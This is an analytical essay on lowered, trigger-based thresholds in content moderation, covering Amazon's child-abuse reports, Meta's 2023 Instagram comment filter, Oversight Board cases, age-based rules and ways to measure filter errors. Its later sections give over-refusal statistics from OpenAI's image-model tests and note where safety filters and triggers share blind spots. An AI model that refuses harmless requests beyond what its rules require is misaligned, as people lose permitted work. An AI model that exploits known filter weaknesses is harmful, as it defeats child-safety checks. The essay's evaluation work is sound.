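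Amazon's reports were mostly wrong as well as unusable. It had checked public web data for AI training against a database of known abuse images. In *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, a spokesperson says Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. Amazon applied this low threshold to every file, without requiring a trigger. In April, Amazon (2026) told Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports, a precision of 0.4%. It retracted the rest.

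These reports also distorted public understanding of AI and child abuse. NCMEC first reported 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, but its *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives more than 400,000. In January, before the retraction, a commentator at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, thought all of Amazon's reports were of known abuse material.

Amazon was more careful with its photo storage service. The service also looks for known images, but people verify the matches, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025, according to Amazon's transparency report. Runway, a video generator company, manually reviews all flagged content and made 516 reports that year, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026).

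Meta's case is closer to a conditional threshold. One of its classifiers looks for minors who claim to be adults, and Meta has used the classifier's predictions to report suspected exploitation. NCMEC complained about false positives. Police told Meta that the reports didn't explain why it thought the user was a minor, so they couldn't get a judge's permission to request records. In December 2025, Meta introduced a label, "Age Assertion Discrepancy", for reports in which the classifier's prediction conflicts with the user's stated age and nothing in the conversation or profile resolves the conflict. A report that relies on a trigger detector as evidence that someone is a child should have a similar label.

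In August 2026, NCMEC said that all eight companies Grassley had questioned, which together made 81% of the 2025 reports, were now sending more useful information. Amazon now has people confirm what it finds on the public web before reporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Totals for 2026 are incomplete, but xAI had made over 127,000 reports by June, compared with 135,000 in all of 2025, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* (2026).

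### Is it better to report too much?

The case for over-reporting is that a missed report can leave a child with an abuser. A company sees only what happens on its own service, while NCMEC and the police may be able to connect a doubtful picture to other evidence. In 2025, NCMEC marked over 53,000 reports as urgent for police, including cases where a child was in immediate danger. Companies also have a legal reason to report when in doubt, because they risk a large fine for knowingly failing to report. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal law for over-reporting when he testified in New Mexico, where officials had called many of the company's tips "trash".

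The argument against reporting is that investigators have limited time, and every useless report takes some of it from a child who needs help. A wrong report can also put an innocent family under investigation. Amazon's false reports named no suspects, so they mainly burdened the people processing them. A million false reports about identifiable users would have done far more harm.

For flags that nobody has reviewed, the case against reporting seems stronger, especially in the threshold band. If a trained reviewer has looked at the item and still can't rule out abuse, reporting it with the doubt clearly stated is easier to defend. Sorting reports by urgency also helps. Meta and NCMEC created a lower-priority category for some sexualised conversations, but a coding error at NCMEC kept sending those reports straight to police task forces. Meta says that fixing the error reduced the number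 of reports without abuse imagery reaching the task forces by about 45%.

### One photograph at three scores

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a sharing service that bans explicit images. The base threshold is 0.70, lowered to 0.50 when the trigger detects a child. The table shows a reasonable set of actions for three possible scores.

| Score for sexual content | No child detected | Child detected |
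|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Publish | Publish |
| 0.60 | Publish | Hold for human review, with no penalty or report unless a reviewer confirms abuse |
| 0.85 | Block as explicit content and offer an appeal | Block, suspend sharing and review urgently; close the account and report only if a reviewer confirms abuse |

If the reviewer finds that the photograph that scored 0.60 shows a toddler on a beach, the service publishes it and records nothing against the account. If it shows abuse, the service closes the account and reports it, as it would if the score had been 0.85, because the reviewer's finding has replaced the score as evidence. A reviewer who finds a child that the trigger missed should handle the photograph as though the trigger had fired.

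## Lowered thresholds in text and platform moderation

A platform can lower a filter's threshold in response to facts it usually knows, such as the country a comment comes from, the age its author has stated or whether a war has just begun in that country. This requires neither a picture of a child nor a second classifier. The clearest example with published numbers is Meta's filter for hateful comments on Instagram in October 2023, where the commenter's location triggered the lower threshold.

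### Meta's comment filter in October 2023

Instagram normally hid a comment as hateful only if Meta's system was at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, Meta halved the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East. It then lowered the threshold to 25%, 55 percentage points below the normal level, for users in the Palestinian territories alone. The Wall Street Journal revealed the change two weeks after the attack, and a letter to Meta from US senator Elizabeth Warren repeats the newspaper's figures.

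Meta called such steps "temporary risk response measures" and had used similar ones in earlier wars and around the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the first cut, to 40%, had good results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A Meta spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold again to match the results elsewhere.

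Some Meta employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023). Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and one employee in the forum thought the company was doing the opposite.

The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* provides more evidence from leaked documents. Silicon UK's *Facebook 'Restricted' Palestinian News Content* reports that an engineer had warned that the change might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and defended it as a response to a "spike in hateful content" from the territories. It said it had since reversed the temporary measures but did not say when.

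### What the percentages imply

If Meta's scores were calibrated, each threshold implies a cost ratio between misses and wrongful hidings, again (1 − *t*)/*t*.

| Where the comment came from | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, relative to a wrongful hiding | Rise in the odds of hate that would justify the cut by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the world | 80% | 0.25 | – |
| Much of the Middle East | 40% | 1.5 | 6 times |
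| Palestinian territories | 25% | 3 | 12 times |

A threshold of 80% implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing a hateful one, while a threshold of 25% implies that missing the hateful comment is three times as bad as hiding the harmless one. One could defend lowering the threshold that far in a week when online threats might lead to killings.

The last column gives another possible defence. A score calibrated in peacetime is too low if hateful comments have become more common since. Under Elkan's correction for a changed base rate, if the odds of hate rise twelvefold, a comment with a score of 25% has an 80% chance of being hateful. Hiding it would then require no less certainty than before the war. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. If the odds that a comment was hateful rose that much,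 the rise would account for most of the reduction in the threshold. But if harmless comments multiplied just as fast, the odds stayed the same and this defence fails.

It also depends on the classifier working equally well in each place, and it may not. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell report that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. Warren's letter cites reports that Instagram hid comments containing the Palestinian flag emoji as potentially offensive. If a classifier mistakes a flag for hostility, it will score harmless comments with flags too high. Many of those comments will come from the place with the lowest threshold, so the same people will be affected by both the inflated scores and the lowered threshold.

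In October 2023, Meta acknowledged internally that it wasn't using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram because the classifier didn't work well enough, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024). Lowering the threshold of a classifier that isn't running has no effect, so the same rule could make moderation stricter in one language without changing it in another.

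Recalibrating the scores on a fresh sample of comments from each region and language would have been a better first step. It would have shown how much of the threshold cut the new base rate justified and how much came from a decision to tolerate more mistakes.

### Equal thresholds or equal results

Meta said it set the 25% threshold so that readers would see about as little hateful material from the Palestinian territories as from neighbouring places. Its critics wanted the same standard of evidence for every writer. A filter generally can't meet both goals when one region produces more hateful comments than another.

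As an invented example, suppose two regions each produce 10,000 comments. In both regions, the classifier catches 80% of the hateful comments and wrongly hides 2% of the harmless ones at a threshold of 40%. At a threshold of 25%, it catches 95% and wrongly hides 6%.

| | Region A at 40% | Region B at 40% | Region B at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments posted | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Hateful comments left visible | 20 | 80 | 20 |
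| Harmless comments hidden | 198 | 192 | 576 |

The lower threshold leaves region B with the same number of visible hateful comments as region A, but it also makes a harmless comment from region B three times as likely to be filtered out.

The case for equal results is strongest if the people reading the comments are in danger. The case for equal thresholds is that people shouldn't lose their harmless comments because their neighbours wrote hateful ones. This objection has less force against the child rules, because the filter is meant to protect the child in the picture and lowering the threshold harms them very little, whereas under Meta's rule the people who set off the trigger are also the people whose speech the filter hides.

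Location is an appealing trigger because it is easy to determine and usually accurate. But it seems a poor guide to whether a post is hateful, since it covers everyone in the territories, including people mourning relatives or reporting the news. Using it also comes close to sorting users by nationality, which would need a much stronger justification than the public evidence provides.

### The Al-Shifa and hostage videos

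Meta told the Oversight Board that it had also lowered its thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, but the Board's decisions don't give the percentages. The change covered Meta's policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. The Board examined the effects in two cases in December 2023. These were its first cases under an expedited procedure, which took 12 days.

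The first case, the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, concerns an Instagram video from the second week of November that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Without human review, Meta's software removed the video under a rule against videos of visible internal organs, then rejected the user's appeal because its classifier gave "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

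After the Board chose the case, Meta found that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs. It also concluded that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had shared it to raise awareness. Meta restored the post with a warning screen.

The Board was right to be cautious in concluding that the lower threshold "may have" made the error worse, and the appeal gives a reason for more caution. If the classifier was highly confident, the video might have exceeded the ordinary threshold too, in which case Meta would have removed it even in peacetime. Publishing the score and both thresholds would show whether it did. Without those figures, the case is only weak evidence about the lowered threshold, though it is good evidence that Meta relied too heavily on automation.

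Whether the video was acceptable depended on why the user had posted it. Meta's classifier apparently couldn't take that into account, and no threshold can fix that. The Board notes that people share more graphic material in wartime to document abuses. A war can therefore increase the number of acceptable posts with high scores along with the number of unacceptable ones, which Elkan's correction doesn't allow for.

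In the second case, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a different classifier threshold would not have kept the post up, though the case is sometimes cited as another failure of the lower thresholds. A Facebook user had posted a video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October. Meta removed it because its rules then banned footage of identifiable victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even if the user was condemning the attack. Meta had put a copy of the video in a matching bank, a store of known files that lets software find and remove identical ones.

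The Board accepted the initial ban as a way to protect the hostages' safety and dignity. It criticised Meta for being slow to relax it once families were sharing the footage to plead for their relatives. Meta began allowing such videos around 20 October, but only from accounts in a programme that gives selected users extra review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November and announced it publicly on 5 December.

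### The Board's criticism and Meta's reply

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, including lower thresholds, and that Meta's measures reduced the risk of missing harmful posts when it had few people to review them. But it objected to erring towards removal for graphic posts that document possible war crimes. Removing those posts can also deprive people nearby of information they need for their safety.

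The Board also thought circumstances had changed by the time of the Al-Shifa video. In the first days after 7 October, there was a danger that attackers would broadcast their violence. The November video from Gaza did not pose that danger, and footage from residents mattered more because journalists had little access to the territory. Yet as of 11 December, Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds. A threshold lowered for an emergency needs an end date, or at least a date by which someone has to justify keeping it low.

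Meta's one precaution was to withhold strikes, the penalties that can lead to a suspended account, when its matching banks triggered an automatic removal. The Board called this helpful but insufficient because the user's post was still removed.

A warning screen would have been a gentler response than removal to many doubtful posts. Adults can still click through to the video, so adding a screen by mistake does less harm than removing a post by mistake. Meta could have lowered the threshold for adding a screen and left the threshold for removal where it was. This would work well only if the screen carried no hidden penalties, such as the exclusion from recommendations that Meta applied to both restored videos. The Board found that exclusion disproportionate for posts meant to raise awareness.

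Meta had already restored both videos, and it said in its formal reply that there would be no further updates because the Board had made no recommendations, according to PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*. The Board had, however, repeated its earlier advice that Meta tell users when software had removed their posts, and publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reversed. That share would be a useful check on a lowered threshold.

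### What is known about the errors

Meta told Warren in January 2024 that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack. It also confirmed that it had lowered the confidence needed for automatic action. Meta did not break the total down by language or region. Even a breakdown would not show how many extra items the lower thresholds affected, because the counts would include items that the ordinary thresholds would have caught.

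Outside investigators found many apparent mistakes, but none could isolate the threshold's effect either. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of suppressed content from over 60 countries, which it said were not necessarily representative. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) tested Instagram with 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones, and found that it hid comments without telling their writers, demoted nongraphic war photographs, and sometimes gave users no way to appeal.

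Someone who doesn't know that their comment is hidden can't appeal, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that there were few mistakes. Human Rights Watch also documented over 300 cases in which people couldn't appeal an account restriction, for example because the button didn't work.

There is even less evidence about the harmful comments that the lower threshold caught. Ynetnews reports good results from the first reduction but gives no counts, and nobody has published counts for the second. It is therefore impossible to say whether moving from 40% to 25% was worthwhile.

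In a follow-up letter, the senators asked Meta for the place, dates, language, reason, new threshold and number of posts affected for every change of this kind in the previous five years. They also asked for the share of posts from Palestinians that Meta had wrongly removed and later reinstated. This is most of what one would need to know about such changes. A company that uses an emergency threshold should record it from the first day, because reconstructing it later may be impossible.

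### When an event trigger comes too late

The trigger can also fail to fire in time after an event. In July 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, and false rumours that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker led to riots. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) examines three Facebook posts that Meta wrongly left up. One urged people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived.

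Meta has a Crisis Policy Protocol for such events and can designate a place as a temporary high-risk location, which allows extra restrictions and monitoring. Meta designated the UK on 6 August. Two of the posts had appeared on 31 July and the third on 4 August, so the Board concluded that Meta acted too late.

An earlier designation might not have been enough. Meta's documents don't say that it lowers classifier thresholds, only that it adds measures such as removing calls to bring weapons. The software had also judged all three posts harmless, even after users reported them and appealed. When people at Meta reviewed the posts, they defended two of them, both with images that were probably AI-generated. A lower threshold can't help much if the classifier's score for a violent post is close to zero, or if the company's own experts disagree about the rule.

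The Board asked Meta to define conditions that would activate the protocol immediately. In a June 2025 update to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), the company said it was assessing whether it could do this. Its teams already look at signals such as a surge in user reports and gaps in normal enforcement. Fixed conditions would make the trigger faster and easier to audit but would cause some false alarms. That tradeoff seems worthwhile if the measures expire quickly unless someone renews them.

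### Meta's higher thresholds since 2025

In January 2025, Meta changed its general policy in the opposite direction, requiring more confidence before removing posts. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some systems that made too many errors, and in some cases required several layers of review. It also relied more on users to report less serious violations before it acted.

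Meta says these steps halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in sharing. It attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to more sharing and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes, a rare public admission that a stricter standard of evidence lets more harmful posts through.

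By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times its level before the change. Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events. In December 2025, it also explained that a change in reviewer training that year had affected the labels it uses to measure prevalence. An adjustment to detection settings in late 2025 then reduced the figure from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Because of these other influences, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the rise comes from the higher thresholds.

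Precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% in mid-2026. Meta bases this number on labelled samples. According to its *Precision metric*, two people may label an item, with a third to break ties. The metric covers most, but not all, enforcement actions.

Average global precision would barely change if another regional rule like the one in 2023 caused many wrong removals. If a region accounted for 1% of removals and half of those were wrong, the average would drop by less than half a percentage point. To show such errors, Meta would have to report precision separately for the places and dates where an emergency threshold applied.

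### The user's age as the trigger

When Meta relaxed its rules in 2025, it said it would still look for less serious material, such as bullying, and hide it from teenagers without waiting for a report, but it gave no thresholds. Age can also change the action taken on the same classifier decision. Instagram put the restored Al-Shifa video behind a warning screen for adults and kept it out of the feeds of users under 18.

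ChatGPT asks for the user's age and also estimates it. When OpenAI introduced this feature in January 2026, it said the model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter rules that limit graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. OpenAI said it would also apply these rules by default when it wasn't confident about someone's age.

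OpenAI described a change in what ChatGPT may produce for teenagers, with no base classifier or offset. A violent role play that is acceptable for an adult is off limits for a 15-year-old, even if the system has no doubt about what the scene contains. This is related to a conditional threshold but isn't quite the same, because lowering a threshold keeps the rule and accepts weaker evidence that someone has broken it. A service can both change its rules and lower its thresholds.

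An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager can restore full access by verifying their age through the identity-checking company Persona, for example with a selfie. This is a better remedy than most image filters can offer, but the user may have to submit a picture of their face to correct the system's mistake.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave no error rates, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the model correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the adults. It then restricts 135 accounts, and a third of them (45) belong to adults. The other ten minors keep the adult rules. A wrongly flagged adult gets the stricter rules in every conversation until they verify their age, so the error lasts longer than a mistake about a single picture. Defaulting to the safer rules probably affects new adult users most, because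 their accounts have the least history.

Roblox, an online games platform popular with children, has long allowed players aged 13 and over to use more words and phrases in chat than younger players. Its chat filter can produce a different version of a message for each recipient, so a 15-year-old may see a phrase that a ten-year-old sees as a row of hash signs. Roblox describes this as a difference in permitted language, not as an offset to the filter's score.

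In January 2026, Roblox began requiring players to complete an age check, by facial estimate or identity document, before they could chat. For players who choose the facial estimate, a classifier that can misjudge age therefore decides which filter applies. A 12-year-old judged to be 13 gets the looser filter, while the stricter filter blocks some harmless words for a 13-year-old judged to be 12.

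Filtering by recipient limits the damage when the filter wrongly hides a phrase from a young player, because older players can still read it. Meta's location rule instead applied to comments based on where their author lived, so a wrongly hidden comment disappeared for readers everywhere.

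## Measuring what the rule changes

A conditional threshold can only add blocks, so a team can measure its effect without labelling all of its traffic. The team can run the filter on the same items with and without the offset, and examine just the items that are blocked only with the offset.

### Running the filter with and without the offset

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Save the base score and the trigger's result for every item over a fixed period, or for a random sample.
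2. Work out two decisions per item, one with the offset in use and one with an offset of zero. The models don't need to run again, because only the threshold differs.
3. Collect the items whose outcome changes. The trigger fired on all of them, and they all score in the threshold band.
4. Draw a random sample of these and have two people label each item without seeing its scores, with a third to settle disagreements. They note whether the item is harmful and whether it shows a real child, a drawn child or an adult. (The law limits who may hold some of these images.)
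5. Report the harmful and harmless shares for each group, with an interval for the sampling error.

In this invented example, the rule changes the outcome for 5,000 images in a week, and reviewers label 400 of them. The last column gives the range of true shares that would fit the sample, calculated with Wilson's method, which works for small counts.

| Who the image shows | Labelled | Harmful | Harmful share | 95% interval |
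|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real child | 250 | 14 | 5.6% | 3.4–9.2% |
| Adult mistaken for a child | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.6–7.0% |
| Drawn child | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| All | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 2.5–6.4% |

If missing a harmful image of a child is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, blocking is worthwhile when more than 1% of the images are harmful. The whole interval for real children is above that. Blocking the images of adults isn't worthwhile, because at the earlier ratio of 4, at least 20% of them would have to be harmful, and their interval ends at 7.0%. The rule is still worthwhile overall, because the 16 catches prevent 1,394 units of harm (14 × 99 + 2 × 4) and the 384 wrongful blocks cause 384. But a quarter of the changed decisions do more harm than good, which can't be seen from the 4.0% average. Fifty labels are too few to justify exempting the drawings.

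The changed items don't include images of children that the trigger missed. Finding those takes a second sample, drawn from images in the band on which the trigger did not fire. Suppose there are 20,000 of these, and reviewers find two harmful images of children in a sample of 1,000. That suggests about 40 in total. The rule caught about 175 (14 in 400, scaled up to 5,000), so the trigger's recall on harmful images of children in the band is about 81%. Because the estimate of missed images is based on only two found in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from 11 to 145, which puts recall between about 55% and 94%.

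A live experiment, in which only half the users get the rule, is a poorer method for an image generator. When the filter blocks a picture, people often reword their prompt and try again, so the two groups soon produce different pictures.

A single run of Stable Diffusion's checker is enough to measure the rule's effect, once someone has edited the code to keep its internal record. In the copy on Hugging Face, the recorded scores already include the threshold and the adjustment. With the default settings, the rule changed the outcome if a special care concept matched and the highest unsafe score was above 0 but no higher than 0.01.

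### Significance tests and constructed test sets

Statistical significance is not much use for judging the rule. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI ran old and new models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and applied McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where two systems differ and checks whether the differences favour one of them. A rule that only lowers the threshold can only add flagged images, so every difference goes the same way. Six newly flagged images are enough for a significant result (*p* = 0.03), even if all six are harmless.

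OpenAI's results also show that a team needs many harmful examples to detect a difference. One of the new models produced unsafe sexual images that got past the filters for 0.52% of the prompts in that category, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. This fourfold difference was not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with one and four unsafe images from 193 prompts.

When harmful or borderline items are rare, a team can construct some. *OVERT* (2025) collects harmless prompts that image generators are likely to refuse and pairs them with harmful versions. To test a conditional threshold, a team could similarly pair scenes with and without a child, and quickly find harmless subjects that the rule handles badly. But whoever builds the set decides how much of it is harmful, so the team still needs real traffic for the break-even test.

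### Estimating the overall error rates

A team that hasn't built the rule yet can estimate its error rates from separate tests of the two detectors. Let *r* be the trigger's recall on sensitive items, and let R₀ and R₁ be the base classifier's recall at the base and lowered thresholds. A share *r* of the harmful sensitive items faces the lowered threshold, and the rest face the base threshold:

**recall = *r* · R₁ + (1 − *r*) · R₀**

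False positives follow the same form. If the trigger fires on a share *f* of the harmless items in some group, and the base classifier wrongly blocks F₀ of them at the base threshold and F₁ at the lowered one, then

**false positive rate = *f* · F₁ + (1 − *f*) · F₀**

The first formula equals R₀ + *r* · (R₁ − R₀), so the rule achieves a fraction *r* of the improvement that would come from lowering the threshold for every sensitive item.

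The next table uses the trigger rates from the test of Sora's under-18 classifier. It assumes that lowering the threshold raises the base classifier's recall from 90% to 98% and its false positive rate from 1% to 6% in every group.

| Group | Trigger fires | Harmful images caught | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real children | 97.9% | 97.8% | 5.9% |
| Real adults | 2.6% | 90.2% | 1.1% |
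| Fictional children | 30.8% | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| Fictional adults | 0.7% | 90.1% | 1.0% |

With a trigger this accurate, real children get nearly all of the possible extra protection, and the rule barely affects adults. The main drawback is that harmless pictures of children are almost six times as likely to be blocked as they would be without the rule. Fictional children get less than a third of the possible extra protection, because OpenAI built the classifier to exclude drawings.

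The trigger's recall, *r*, doesn't affect whether the lower threshold is worthwhile for pictures of children, provided *r* is the same for harmful and harmless ones. A better trigger then applies the lower threshold to more of both in the same proportion, so *r* cancels out. Where it applies, the lower threshold raises the base classifier's recall by 8 points and its false positive rate by 5 points. If missing a harmful picture is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, this is worthwhile when more than about 0.6% of the pictures of children are harmful.

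Wrongly flagged adults raise the break-even rate of harm among pictures of children. If 5% of images show real children and the rest show real adults, the rule wrongly blocks about 2,450 more pictures of children and about 1,250 more of adults per million images, and the break-even rate is nearly 1%. That is about twelve times the prevalence of adult nudity that Meta reports for Facebook. To break even, a service with similar traffic would need a smaller offset, a better base classifier or a much greater weight on missed harm relative to wrongful blocks.

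### The trigger's precision in ordinary traffic

On the same mix of images, 5% of which show real children, Sora's trigger would have a precision of about 66%, compared with almost 98% on the realistic images in OpenAI's test.

Triggers may do worse on pictures from the open web. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 ways of detecting children, including software that estimates age from faces, models that answer questions about an image, and searches for words such as "toddler" in captions. They wanted to remove images of children from training data, but the detectors could also serve as triggers. They included drawings of children and children whose bodies were only partly visible, which makes the task harder than recognising a child in a portrait.

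The table shows some of the best results. The first two rows come from 9,937 images of people in one web collection, and the last two from 1,985 images in another. The last column gives precision recalculated for traffic in which 5% of images show children.

| Detector | Children detected | Other images flagged | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 30% |
| LLaVA with the caption, plus a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 12% |
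| Amazon Rekognition, image only | 86.1% | 7.1% | 39% |
| Amazon Rekognition, plus a language model reading the caption | 92.4% | 13.3% | 27% |

LLaVA is an open model that answers questions about pictures. Giving it the caption and adding a list of 556 words that refer to children raised the share detected by six percentage points, but more than tripled the false alarms, partly because the search also matched parts of words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

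Adding the text looks like a bad tradeoff for a conditional threshold. With the same assumed base classifier, it would raise the rule's recall on images of children from 97.0% to 97.5%, but also raise false positives on other images from 1.5% to 2.8%. Creţu and colleagues had good reason to choose the more sensitive detector, since any image of a child it missed would stay in the training data. In a content filter, the base threshold still applies to images the detector misses.

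### When both detectors miss the same images

The recall formula assumes that the trigger fires as often on harmful images of children in the threshold band as on other images of children. It overestimates recall if both detectors tend to miss the same images, such as crowded scenes.

In this invented example, a fifth of the harmful images of children are crowded. The base classifier's overall figures are still 90% at the base threshold and 98% at the lowered one.

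| | Clear images | Crowded images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful images | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Caught at the base threshold | 97% | 62% | 90% |
| In the threshold band | 2% | 32% | 8% |
| Trigger's recall | 98% | 50% | 88% |
| Caught with the rule | 99% | 78% | 94.8% |

The rule misses 5.2% of harmful images. A team that tested the trigger only on clear portraits would measure its recall at 98% and predict that the rule misses about 2%. A team that knew the trigger's overall recall was 88% would still predict only 2.9%. Both predictions are too low because four-fifths of the images in the band are crowded, which lowers the trigger's recall there to only about 60%.

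The overlap can have only a limited effect on recall. If the trigger missed only 2.1% of harmful images of children, as in the Sora test, recall could not fall below 95.9% even if all the missed images were in the band. The greater danger is that the test images were easier than the harmful ones, which would make the measured recall too high.

No one has measured how often a trigger and a base classifier miss the same images, although Rando and colleagues suspected such overlap in Stable Diffusion's checker. The closest evidence comes from the prompt and image checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0. In the standard mode, both checks missed the same images somewhat more often than chance would predict. In the mode that reasons before drawing, OpenAI found that 58 of 464 harmful images escaped both checks, compared with about 56 expected if the errors were independent. The overlap was modest, but these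 checks examined different material. It is probably larger in Stable Diffusion's checker, where both detectors share one embedding.

False positives can overlap too. An image of an adult in swimwear may get a raised nudity score and also set off the trigger because the person looks young. If the trigger wrongly fired on 10% of the harmless adult images in the band, instead of 2.6%, the rule would block 1.5% of harmless adult images, instead of 1.1%. The with-and-without comparison avoids this problem because it counts the images on which both errors occur, so the formulas are best kept for planning.

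### What OpenAI's tests show about stricter filtering

In its March 2025 tests of 4o image generation, OpenAI first measured the system with only its prompt and image filters, then let the chat model refuse requests as well. Like a lower threshold, this extra layer stops more harmful images but may also stop more harmless ones. OpenAI has not published a similar comparison with and without a conditional threshold.

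The table shows how often the system avoided an unsafe output and how often it avoided refusing an acceptable request. Red-team prompts are deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

| Prompts | Safe, filters only | Safe, with chat refusals | Not over-refused, filters only | Not over-refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red team | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
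| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red team's prompts, the refusals cut unsafe outputs by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals more than doubled, from 5.9% to 14.4%. On realistic prompts, unsafe outputs fell and wrongful refusals rose by only 0.3 percentage points each. A team that tested only on adversarial prompts would greatly overestimate both effects in ordinary use.

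Wrongful refusals on realistic prompts still rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. Most real requests are harmless, so even a small percentage can affect many people. OpenAI doesn't give the number of harmful and harmless prompts behind these rates, which readers would need to compare the gain and the loss as counts.

The results also vary with the kind of harm. For erotic content, the refusals raised the safe rate on the human red team's 364 examples from 0.971 to 0.979, a difference of about three examples. Correct non-refusals fell from 0.912 to 0.884. That 2.8-point loss is much smaller than the 8.5 points lost across all categories, so an average over every kind of harm poorly predicts the effect of a rule that covers only one.

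Sora 2's results look more like a test of a conditional threshold, because the system applied extra safeguards when a video showed a real person. OpenAI ran each test prompt through a version of the video model without its usual refusals, then checked whether the filters blocked the output.

| Sexual content and nudity | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
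| With a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |

The filters did better on both measures when the video used a likeness. A lower threshold alone can't explain this, because lowering it never reduces the number of harmless videos blocked. Perhaps the extra classifiers for real people were more accurate, or the prompts with likenesses were easier to judge. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it uses two different groups of videos. OpenAI could have separated them by also running the likeness videos through the ordinary safeguards.

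OpenAI's published figures for the first Sora don't show how often its filters wrongly blocked acceptable requests. OpenAI reports 97.25% "accuracy" for nudity and suggestive content at the input stage and 97.59% after the output checks. It calculated both figures only from requests that broke the rules, so they measure recall, and a filter that blocked every video would score 100%. The ChatGPT Images 2.5 tests don't include a rate of wrongful refusals either.

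### How often Stable Diffusion's checker is wrong

The best measurements of false positives come from Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They ran the checker on three collections of safe images, so every flag was a mistake. It flagged 1.1% of 11,685 pictures without people, 1.2% of 11,628 pictures of people from a widely used research collection, and 4.7% of 11,106 more loosely gathered web pictures of people.

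The web collection also had labels for perceived age:

| Age group | Images | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 745 | 9.1% |
| 15 to 29 | 2,535 | 6.8% |
| 30 to 64 | 2,980 | 4.0% |
| 65 and over | 223 | 5.8% |

Pictures of children were more than twice as likely to set off the checker as pictures of adults aged 30 to 64. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals (7.3–11.4% for children and 3.3–4.8% for the adults) don't overlap. But according to the text, the checker did worst on people aged 15 to 29, which contradicts the paper's table, so the age results are less certain than the totals.

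Leu and colleagues don't measure how much of the gap between children and adults is due to the special care rule. Many of the wrongly flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, and such pictures could easily exceed the ordinary thresholds. The rule might account for anywhere from none to most of the 68 false positives among children.

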